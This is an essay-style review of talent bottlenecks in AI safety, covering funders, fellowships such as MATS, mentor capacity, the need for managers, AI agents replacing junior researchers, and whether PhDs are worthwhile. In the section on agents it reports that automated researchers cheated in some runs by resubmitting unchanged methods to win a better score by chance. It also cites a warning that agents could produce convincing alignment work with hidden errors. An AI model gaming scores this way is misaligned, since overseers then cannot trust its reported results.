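Replying to Hobbhahn on behalf of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field, Ajeya Cotra said it wanted to spend more on AI safety, but she was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical research. She had held off inviting open applications because she could not have kept up. She also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate, since inexperienced founders often ran into complications. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, expected the fund to prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations even if its donations doubled.

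Another reader once thought existing organisations should simply hire more people, but concluded after talking to some of these organisations that growth was harder than it looked. Large groups need more management and change direction slowly, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of the others. Teichman found in interviews that, by late 2025, some large organisations could have supervised more people but had reached a headcount limit.

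In the comments, a machine learning engineer who had managed a team described a year and a half of rejections from safety organisations, and later added that the post had led to a good position. In that case a suitable job existed, but the engineer had lacked an introduction.

Kidd's later post revived Hobbhahn's argument and blamed funders for deliberately holding back young organisations. A critic replied that anyone who only wants the field to grow can join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb large numbers of people. The critic also expected many inexperienced founders to end up selling training material to AI companies. Kidd answered that he knew of two such businesses, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promote safety. Neither side had data on how many suitable founders lack support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports no solid evidence that founders are in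 short supply, and guesses that a few tens of organisations start each year and that only a few of those matter.

The evidence on grantmakers is somewhat better. The same review cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would give away an average of $5 million to $10 million. Hazell says good opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money. It does not fund some categories of project, so founders it can't support have few alternatives.

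Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same time. Żurek suspects that funders could not grow much faster without making worse decisions, though no funder has said so. If so, money is available but slow to reach new employers, because someone with good judgement has to read each proposal. Kidd also names grantmakers, founders and people who build the field's institutions as the limit on growth.

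Funding for training seems to have become easier to find in 2026. MATS (2026) added a third yearly cohort. It also raised its stipend for winter 2027 from $5,000 to $6,400 a month and the maximum computing budget for technical fellows from $8,000 to $16,000. If MATS had been mainly short of money, it would more likely have spent the money for these increases on extra places. Competition for the best fellows, or experiments that need more computing, might also explain the increases.

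Hiring is harder to judge because no public count shows how many vacancies a recent fellow could fill, though companies were advertising for alignment researchers in late 2026. Counting advertised jobs would mislead, because in one analysis that Żurek cites, nearly half of the AI company positions on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, which few fellowships teach.

### Why some places stay empty

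Żurek also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. These include at least a few governance programmes, although most governance programmes had plenty of applications. She based this on her own research, which she had not yet published, and did not say how many places were empty. If she is right, adding places at the under-filled fellowships would achieve nothing until they could fill the ones they had.

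Mentors may find too few people they want. In summer 2023, one MATS mentor took nobody because no applicant met the mentor's standard. A mentor who can spare only an hour or two a week has good reason to leave a place empty if the next candidate would need five hours, so places can stay empty even when supervision is scarce.

Programmes also compete for the same candidates. One applicant interviewed with 12 MATS mentors in 2024 and received offers from five, an unusually large number, but went elsewhere (*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*). When a preferred candidate withdraws late, the next person on the list may already have accepted another offer.

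Another possibility is that selection misses good people. Żurek thinks this is likely where a few staff must read thousands of applications, and suggests that programmes refer candidates they narrowly reject to one another. This would take little effort and would show whether those candidates were good enough. If other programmes also rejected them, the admission standard would be the real obstacle.

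All three explanations concern fellowships. An empty place on a ten-week programme says nothing about whether its graduates can find work.

### Why fellowships can have spare mentors when employers do not

MATS asks mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow for about 12 weeks. It pays the fellows, and its research managers meet most of them weekly to help with planning and obstacles. An employer has to supervise a researcher and also find a salary and enough useful work for years.

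Fellowships also produce a surplus of graduates because they are shorter than jobs. Suppose a senior researcher can guide one junior person at a time. A researcher who takes a new fellow in each of MATS's three yearly cohorts will guide 12 people in four years, while one who manages the same employee for four years will guide only one. The weekly effort could be the same, but a field that puts much of its supervision into fellowships will train people far faster than it can employ them.

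The shortage of jobs may partly explain the surplus of mentors. A researcher at a company with a headcount limit can't hire an assistant but can apply to be a mentor at MATS, which will provide one and pay for them. The application then looks like spare teaching capacity, even though the researcher might have preferred to hire.

One could test this view by asking mentors whether they would keep their fellow for several years if somebody else paid the salary. Nobody seems to have asked, but acceptance rates for fellowship extensions are partial evidence. MATS funds some fellows for another six to 12 months with continued mentorship, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Pivotal, which offers extensions of up to six months, accepted about 90% in its last cohort. Fellows therefore seem to get up to a year of further supervision fairly easily when the mentor's employer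 does not have to pay, which favours the view that jobs and money are scarcer. The rates probably overstate how available mentors are, though, because a fellow whose mentor had no more time would have had little reason to apply.

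## The view that the field needs experienced people more than beginners

On a third view, AI safety already attracts plenty of capable beginners but lacks people who can set a research direction, manage a team or run an organisation. More mentors and more jobs would not help much if nobody could fill these harder roles. People who hold this view want experienced staff for the work they would do themselves, even if some of them never teach, whereas people who worry about supervision want more senior researchers to teach juniors. They can also recruit from outside the field, since a good manager may come from a hospital or a software company.

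### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In early 2024 MATS set out to check a claim often heard in the field, that its main bottleneck was research leadership. Its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum name) sorted the people whom employers wanted into three types:

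- Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research and use each result to decide what to try next.
- Connectors link theory with experiments and create new lines of research.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but do their best work managing people and projects, or communicating.

| Who was hiring or funding | What they wanted most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Experienced iterators, then amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
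| Non-profits with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Non-profits with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators | Growing teams need managers |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then connectors | They prefer work on existing directions to new ones |
| Universities | Iterators, with more interest in connectors than elsewhere | They value links to older work on AI |

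The claim about research leadership was partly true. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, and even there employers often valued collaboration more than original ideas. Few organisations wanted another connector unless they already had a strong record, but MATS was receiving many applications from inexperienced people who hoped to become connectors.

Counting the people each employer wanted understates the importance of managers. In the comments, yams wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team considered managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. In reply, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, making a manager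 worth 2.5 to 5 employees. On that estimate, an employer who wants 50 iterators and ten managers may be unable to grow until it finds the managers. However, many organisations promote managers from within, so they need to hire fewer from outside.

The low demand for connectors may also be due to who was interviewed. One reader compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need with asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The MATS staff had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. If the field should have many more organisations, as Hobbhahn argued, it will need more people with ideas to found them.

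### What employers expected by late 2025

In 2024 the interviewees' predictions about future needs were inconsistent. By the end of 2025, when Teichman held his 23 interviews for MATS Research, employers agreed more. They still wanted iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance. In reply to a reader, MATS Research added that AI companies were already looking for iterators with unusually good research taste, or for people who combined the two roles.

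Teichman also found that AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting safety techniques into products. Engineers who do the product work have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The work requires years of software experience, nobody can practise it outside such a company, and the companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. A recent fellow therefore has little chance of getting one, and an experienced engineer from elsewhere starts at a disadvantage.

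### Whether programmes train too many researchers

Topaz, agucova and Bates argue in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* (2026) that if employers increasingly want managers and organisers, most training programmes are preparing people for other jobs. They call the missing people generalists, such as programme managers, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. They count around 300 people from about seven programmes for non-research roles, compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026.

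The imbalance is smaller than it looks. The authors loosely count a few thousand AI safety researchers and a few hundred people in the field's other jobs. In both groups, programmes therefore train very roughly one new person a year for each person already working.

Their evidence from hiring is more persuasive. They report that an advertised research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a job for a generalist may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. Those include general competence, commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. The figures come from their own experience and from anecdotes about unnamed organisations. They also had an interest in showing that the shortage was real, because the post announced a new programme for generalists, the Generator Residency.

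Topaz and colleagues say that so few of the hundreds of applicants were suitable because programme managers, unlike accountants or lawyers, can't do good work with little knowledge of AI safety. A reader who did similar work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects disagreed, and thought a really good manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks. One of the authors replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers can take months to learn enough to make them well, if they ever do.

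Others agree that managers are scarce but defend research training as the way to produce them. In a discussion of an earlier post with the same complaint, an experienced hiring manager preferred a researcher who had moved into management to a career manager with an MBA, on the grounds that the researcher could learn to manage people adequately on the job but the career manager could not learn enough of the technical work to set good priorities. Another commenter agreed, because they had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an organisation and all of them had dropped out.

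This defence works best for people who choose between research projects. It is weaker for people who recruit staff or run conferences, since they don't have to spot flawed experiments. If research fellowships are supposed to supply managers, they seem to do it slowly. Topaz and colleagues say fellows rarely go into other kinds of work, though again they have only anecdotes.

### AI agents and junior research work

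A beginner's first job is often to run experiments someone else designed. AI agents, language models that can use a computer and work through a long task by themselves, now do much of this work. Some of Teichman's interviewees at AI companies said their way of working had changed completely in three years, and that teams were moving towards agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did. They noticed when the agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, while juniors tended to accept code that someone later had to rewrite. If that pattern holds, agents replace part of what a junior does and make a senior more productive.

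Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much alignment work agents can do alone. Each team of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, received a small language model with a known fault, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap that the method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

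For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting the chips, while a human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

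Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea and could not improve it after seeing how it did, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance, because some of the highest scores are partly luck.

In another of their experiments, the agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, which counts against the view that agents mainly need an experienced person to point them in the right direction. But people had already made the most important choices when they decided which faults mattered and built tests that could detect them. And 2.5 years is not much experience compared with that of people who lead research teams.

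The method also worked on a model close to a commercial product. In about 60 hours, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an audit of the same ten faults. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Agents did far worse on questions that came without a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and a separate sum for chips to work on each question. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

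The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators asked beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they failed when they had to decide what a result meant and what to do next. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

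Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The same model thus did well when it had a score to measure its success, and badly when it had to judge its success for itself. Much alignment research requires that kind of judgment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents could produce convincing work on such questions with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company could then release a misaligned system believing it was safe. This is a reason to have experienced people check the work, though if the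 paper's argument is right, they would miss some of the errors too.

Even where a score exists, somebody has to watch how agents get it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

### Where the next senior researchers would come from

Agents can make beginners more useful as well as replace them. A newcomer who writes training code slowly can have an agent write it and fit more experiments into a ten-week fellowship. Some of the best evidence that agents can do a junior researcher's work came from Chen, who was working with agents as a fellow in Anthropic's programme.

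This kind of practice may also be how people acquire judgement. According to yams and colleagues, iterators develop research taste by running many experiments while taking part in the field's discussions. With agents, a junior might run in one year the experiments that used to take three. The gain would depend on the junior predicting and interpreting the results. The engineers Teichman's interviewees described, who accepted whatever code the agent gave them, were not learning much.

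Employers who stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of seniors. If 10% of the field's senior researchers left each year and nobody replaced them, about 59% would remain after five years. An individual employer has little reason to prevent this shortage, because the juniors it pays to train can leave for a competitor.

How much this matters depends on how soon agents develop judgement. Anyone who expects that within two or three years has little reason to start training people who will take longer to mature. Those who doubt it should want juniors to keep getting real research work, even where an agent would do it for less. The employers in Teichman's interviews expected to need more good judgement from people, which suggests they will still need a way to develop it in them.

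### Experienced people from other fields

The quickest way to get people with 15 years' experience is to recruit them from other fields. The 2024 MATS interviews suggested that this should be easiest for amplifiers, since those fields have many good managers and AI safety organisations had often hired them successfully. However, too few amplifiers were making the move.

Successif, Consultants for Impact and 80,000 Hours advise professionals who want to change careers. Established technical leaders can apply for Anthropic's residency, and other engineers can apply for the ordinary research fellowships. Nearly all iterators had proved themselves in another field, often engineering, before they came to AI safety. Managers have fewer options. The Generator Residency took applications for 15 to 30 places in summer 2026, but its founders designed it mainly for ambitious junior people. Some older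 readers pointed out that they couldn't leave their families for three months in California.

In 2026 two people who were trying to enter the field interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were also trying to enter it, along with seven people who ran organisations or worked on recruitment. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and health care. Thirteen of them called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

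Slow hiring was one reason. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Many candidates got no useful feedback on why they were rejected, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described their experience in the wrong terms.

Candidates also had trouble showing their ability. Five people involved in hiring described checking applicants' values with questions that favoured insiders, such as which events and programmes they had attended. Three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. As a result, someone who has run a government department may look less committed than a recent graduate who knows the field's vocabulary.

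Much of the entry-level work is also unpaid or badly paid, which wears people down. Seven of the professionals eventually could no longer justify the effort. Five had started projects of their own instead of waiting for a job.

Employers have reasons to be cautious about hiring for experience. One organisation found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A field-builder who commented on *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* had struggled with people hired from outside because they lacked context. That organisation found many of its best staff by noticing which volunteers got things done, and now runs volunteer days to find more.

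The interviews can't show whether employers are turning away people they need. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about the problem, and the interviewers didn't compare those who had found jobs with those who hadn't. One hiring manager did tell them of routinely seeing at least 20 apparently qualified candidates in a round, far more than the zero to five that Topaz and colleagues report. Part of the gap may come from requiring candidates to know AI safety already. In an earlier round of interviews by the same pair, several employers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks, and one had hired a person with no AI safety experience who did so and greatly improved the organisation's work. The employers disagreed about research managers, who some thought would struggle without a research background.

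One interviewee suggested borrowing from the Presidential Management Fellowship, through which the US government used to recruit people with graduate degrees in any subject. Candidates took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing a problem. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to endorse such a test, so a group of organisations would have to agree to trust one another's results.

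## How long newcomers take to produce useful work

Employers and programme staff disagree about newcomers partly because they mean different things by useful work. Hobbhahn's higher estimate of unused talent included anyone who could contribute after six months of decent mentoring. The employers Teichman interviewed wanted people who could work with little supervision. A shortage of supervisors eases only when newcomers can guide others.

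Useful work can mean a first competent experiment, a first paper, working without close guidance, or supervising others. Newcomers can run a competent experiment within weeks or months, and there are fairly good records of how soon MATS fellows publish. The evidence on how long it takes to become independent or supervise others is limited to rough figures and individual careers.

### A first competent experiment

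Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has published a training plan for people who know basic Python and some machine learning and want to study what happens inside models. Newcomers spend at most a month on essentials, such as coding a small language model from scratch. For the next two to four weeks they do throwaway projects of one to five days each. They then work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping a project at the end of its sprint unless it is going well. Someone who follows the plan full time starts running real experiments in the second month.

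One of his exercises gives an idea of the difficulty. The learner feeds a small model 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and records the model's internal activity on each. The learner then subtracts the sad average from the happy average to get a "steering vector", a list of numbers to add to the model's internal activity while it writes. A second model rates how happy the text sounds, and the rating should be higher than without the vector.

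A beginner can probably use a steering vector to make a model's text more cheerful within a day or two. That isn't yet a competent experiment, because it hasn't ruled out that any vector of that size would change the text, or that asking the model to be cheerful would work better. Nanda warns of a published case in which a team thought its method for making a model forget things relied on a meaningful vector, until later work found that a random one did just as well. Professionals also miss such checks, so there is no clear point at which a newcomer becomes competent.

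The plan is advice, and nobody seems to have timed a group of beginners following it. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has good teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. Research that depends on long training runs probably takes longer to learn. He seems to expect applicants to reach this milestone before a fellowship starts, since for winter 2023–24 he asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. They could have prepared for years, though, so the test doesn't measure how long they took to reach that level.

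AI tools have probably helped newcomers produce useful work sooner. Nanda thought his MATS fellows in early 2025 were much better than those of about six months before, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models, though he was comparing different people from memory. Tools have improved since, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for a research project. But Nanda advises learners not to paste in model-written code for their exercises, and he tells researchers to rewrite their key experiments by hand before publishing. An agent can produce the steering vector in minutes, but the learner still has to think of comparing it with a random one.

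### A first paper

Most fellows finish a programme without the publications they think they need. At the end of summer 2023, 75% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in alignment. That share had risen during the programme, and MATS thought fellows might have underestimated the obstacle at first. At the end of winter 2023–24 the share was over 60%, but it had fallen during the programme. MATS staff suspected that the winter fellows had stuck to publishable projects, while the summer fellows had changed direction repeatedly.

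Switching projects can be good training. Some mentors told fellows to do it often and to worry less about output, so that they would develop better judgement. A fellow who leaves without a paper may therefore have learned more than one who spent the whole time polishing a safe result, but an employer can't tell this from a publication list alone.

MATS expected fellows to write up their work during the extension, and said that the results were usually their first publications. Figures on two unsigned web pages, from the same set as the 2026 admissions analysis, give an idea of how long this takes. Both pages appear to use MATS's own records. MATS (2026) reports an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) uses a tracker of alumni publications. Cohort numbers ending in .1 seem to refer to people who stayed for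 the extension.

| Cohort | Main programme | Published, according to the survey | Published, according to the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | 7 of 10 (70%) | no data |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| 5.1 | Winter 2023–24 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| 6.1 | Summer 2024 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
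| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| 7.1 | Winter 2024–25 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| 8.1 | Summer 2025 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | no data | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The survey suggests a lag but can't measure it. Fellows from summer 2023 had two years to publish, while those from summer 2025 had barely finished the main programme. Each group contains only 4 to 20 people. With seven successes out of ten, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, and with six out of 18, from 16% to 56%. Alumni also chose whether to answer, and those whose careers were going well had more reason to, which would raise the figures. The analysis counted blank answers as no, which lowers them.

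The tracker is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who replies. It covers 96 of the 98 fellows from summer 2025 and 73 of the 77 from the winter before. With the two groups in each cohort combined, 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had published after about six months, by MATS's estimate of the time elapsed. The share was 59% for summer 2025 and 76 to 77% for the two cohorts before that. So about half of fellows seem to publish something within roughly a year of the programme.

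Time since the programme doesn't fully explain who has published. The winter 2023–24 fellows had the longest to publish, but only 65% of those in the tracker had done so. The tracker also counts any publication after the programme, even if the person had published before. In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor of publishing afterwards was the score applicants received for their earlier publications, so someone who has never published probably takes longer than these figures suggest.

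In the survey, 77% of the 73 respondents from cohorts before summer 2025 had published something, but only 40% had a paper at a top conference. Midway through the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors judged that 43 of 56 fellows could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year if they wanted to. Over two years later, the tracker listed publications of any kind for 33 of 51 people from that cohort. Some fellows may have taken jobs where they didn't need to publish, but the mentors were probably too optimistic.

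### Working without close guidance

Fellowships give limited practice in working independently. In summer 2023, only about a quarter of fellows told MATS they had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between.

The following winter, fellows rated their own ability to direct research on a scale from 1 to 10. At 3, a person is seldom sure when to abandon a line of research. At 5, they notice that they are stuck but may not find a better direction. At 8, they can usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and at 10 they could lead a team. The average rating rose by 1.35 points during the programme. At that pace a fellow would go from 3 to 8 in about nine months, but the first few points are probably the easiest to gain, and beginners are poor judges of their own skill. Halfway through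 the programme, mentors rated the same fellows 7.2 on average. Either many fellows were already close to independence when they arrived, or mentors who met them for two hours a week gave generous ratings.

The length of a doctorate is a better guide, since a PhD is supposed to train someone to do original research alone. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* puts it at three to seven years, depending on the country. That range measures the time to earn the degree, and some students are independent well before they graduate, while others still aren't by then.

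Critics of PhDs don't claim that the alternatives are much quicker. One critic compared a doctorate with five years as a research engineer, and thought the engineer would have research skills similar to or somewhat better than those of most PhD graduates. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at producing people who can lead research. But he recommends a research engineering job on a strong team for people who want to be excellent at running experiments. He and the critic disagree about where people best learn to work independently, but both expect training to take several years.

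### Why research taste takes so long to learn

Independence depends mostly on research taste, and researchers get few chances to test theirs. Chris Olah points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months. If each project lasts four months, a five-year PhD provides only 15 tests. The results are also hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through a bug and a poor one can succeed by luck.

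In *My research process* (2025), Nanda uses "taste" for every judgement in a project that has no obvious right answer, and compares learning it to training a neural network on too little data. Researchers soon get better at guessing whether a strange result is a bug, because they can often find out the same day. The choice of a problem may take months or years to prove right or wrong, so newcomers can expect to be bad at it long after they have become good at running experiments. Nanda suggests that in the meantime they borrow a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper.

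Newcomers tend to become confident before they develop good judgement. Nanda often mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea and respond badly to criticism, and he finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps a lot. Experience from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring bad habits.

Mentors help trainees learn faster by giving feedback before a project ends. Nanda advises trainees to write down what they expect the mentor to say before asking, and to find out why whenever they guess wrong. A fellow who predicts three answers before each of ten weekly meetings makes 30 comparisons in a programme that leaves time to finish only one or two projects. Trainees can also list 20 project ideas, score each out of ten, and compare their scores with the mentor's. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei says that working closely with a very successful researcher forced him to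 develop better taste, because such people have no interest in small improvements.

But the trainee learns the mentor's opinion, which may be wrong. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda discussed his work on small models trained on simple mathematical tasks. By 2025 he no longer recommended such work because he considered the models too artificial, and he had also given up on fully reverse-engineering how a model works. A trainee who had learned to predict his answers perfectly in 2023 would have learned some preferences that he later dropped. Results from the trainee's own projects come slowly, but they can correct an error that mentor and trainee share.

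Papers are another source of practice. A reader can stop after the introduction, guess the method and main results, and then read on to check. This gives little practice at spotting ideas that will fail, though, because such ideas are seldom published.

### Supervising others

Nanda's career shows how fast the whole route can be. After a degree at Cambridge, he did several research internships and worked at Anthropic. According to AXRP, he was doing independent research by early 2023, and MATS lists him as a mentor for winter 2022–23. He began mentoring at about the time he began working independently, and by age 26 he was leading his team at Google DeepMind.

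Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his quick rise was "mostly luck". He had entered interpretability when it was tiny and about to grow, and people who join such a field early can quickly become some of its most experienced members. A newcomer in 2026 has many more people ahead of them. Nanda's career also can't show what is typical, because people write about researchers who rose quickly and seldom about those who took ten years or left.

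People seem to learn supervision mainly by doing it. One MATS mentor from winter 2023–24 thought the programme had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. They planned to take two or three interns the next summer, but would have felt ready for only one or two without the programme. On average, mentors estimated that the programme had improved their mentoring by 18%, though it is unclear what that figure means in practice.

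Nobody seems to have published how long former fellows take to return as mentors, or what share of them ever do. MATS could work out both from its own lists. How long they take matters because, in the earlier growth model, the number of supervisors would grow by only about 10% a year if each took seven years to train.

### Two illustrative timelines

The two people below are fictional, and most of the durations are assumptions.

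A software engineer starts Nanda's plan in January while keeping her job. The month of basics and three weeks of small projects add up to about 280 hours at a full-time pace. At ten hours a week, she finishes them in 28 weeks, in mid-July. From August to November she does a part-time project under a mentor. One fellowship rejects her, and another accepts her for the following June. She spends ten weeks on the main programme and six months on an extension, and posts her first paper in February, a little over two years after she began.

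That spring she gets a research job. A senior colleague chooses her first two questions, and after that she chooses more of them herself. At three projects a year, after two years she has seen the results of six choices and needs little guidance. The whole route takes a little over four years, including six months waiting for a fellowship place. Quitting her previous job at the start would have saved about five months of preparation, but she would have lost her salary.

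A doctoral student in computer vision becomes interested in alignment two years into a five-year PhD. He already trains models every week, so he runs his first decent alignment experiment after six weeks. His supervisor lets him change topic, and he posts a paper after ten months. He has time for about nine projects in the three remaining years, and he graduates able to choose his own research questions.

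He takes three years to produce useful work counting from his first alignment reading, but five counting from the start of his PhD, slightly longer than the engineer. His earlier training helps him more with experiments than with taste. In much of machine learning a method succeeds if it raises a score, so he may need a year to get used to readers who want to know why it worked. If his supervisor hadn't let him change topic, he would have had to do alignment in the evenings or leave.

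### Whether long training is worth starting if AI advances quickly

Someone who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If AI systems can do most alignment research by then, the training may come too late to be useful. Students often contribute before they graduate, though people who make this argument usually assume they don't.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a person who starts work now does one unit of useful research a year for *T* years, until AI systems do it better. If they first do a PhD, they do *r* units a year for *d* years and *m* units a year afterwards. The PhD produces more in total if *rd* + *m*(*T* − *d*) is greater than *T*. When *m* is greater than 1, this means *T* must be greater than *d*(*m* − *r*)/(*m* − 1).

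A five-year PhD that triples a person's yearly output increases their total research output if they have more than 7.5 years left when they start, assuming they do nothing useful before graduating. If they do half as much useful research during the PhD as a full-time employee, the threshold falls to 6.25 years. If the PhD raises that same student's later output by only half, the threshold is ten years.

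One defender of PhDs put *m* at three because the best researchers achieve far more than average ones. At that figure, someone with ten years left could spend five of them in training and still achieve more overall. But people also improve in jobs, so *m* has to compare the person after a PhD with the same person after five years of work. Neither Gleave nor the critic who preferred five years as a research engineer has data on this. If the critic is right, *m* is close to 1 and a PhD is hardly ever worthwhile by this measure, though *m* could be large for the few people who become research leads if Gleave is right about training them.

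The value of *r* depends on the thesis. PhD students spend most of their time on research, so one who works on AI safety from the first year gives up fairly little. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* defends PhDs in general, but concedes that doing one purely to build skills looks worse if powerful AI is very close. It also concedes that academics find it harder to work on the most advanced models, which matters more if those are the models that soon become dangerous.

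Yash Bhalgat writes in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* that a problem worth four years of work today may be solved or irrelevant halfway through. He still thinks a PhD can make sense for students who choose problems that stay relevant, such as evaluation, data and safety. This relies heavily on the judgement of first-year students, who are least able to tell which problems will last.

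Critics also doubt that PhD supervision is worth the time. According to *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a student may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert on the subject, while a company or non-profit usually offers more contact and a team to learn from. It also says that the quality of the mentor matters more than the type of institution, and that employers in AI safety care about good work, not degrees. For someone who can't get such a job, though, a weekly meeting is a lot of supervision. At an hour a week for 45 weeks a year, it adds up to 225 hours over five years, more than ten times what the median MATS fellow gets.

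*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) argues that a PhD is often better than independent research for people who have finished a programme like MATS without a firm plan. It also suggests applying as a fallback, because the job market is so competitive. This route is slow, since someone who applied in late 2024 couldn't start until about September 2025, and missing the deadline meant waiting another year.

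Forecasts of AI timelines are a weak basis for deciding whether to do a PhD. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that they are so uncertain that a person's suitability for a particular PhD can easily matter more than the median date. Some people find PhDs very hard emotionally, and a correct forecast is of little use to a student who quits in misery after two years. Students who are happy in their PhD can also leave early if they learn that time is short, and they will still have two years of papers and practice. The calculation above leaves out this option because it assumes that students finish the PhD.

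Someone who talks to many aspiring researchers has heard some of them give a different argument for doing a PhD. They say they would have no effect if AI arrived soon, so they may as well plan for a slower future. He thinks they underestimate what they could do in a short time, especially outside research, in governance or outreach. He also thinks they place too much trust in forecasts of AI progress.

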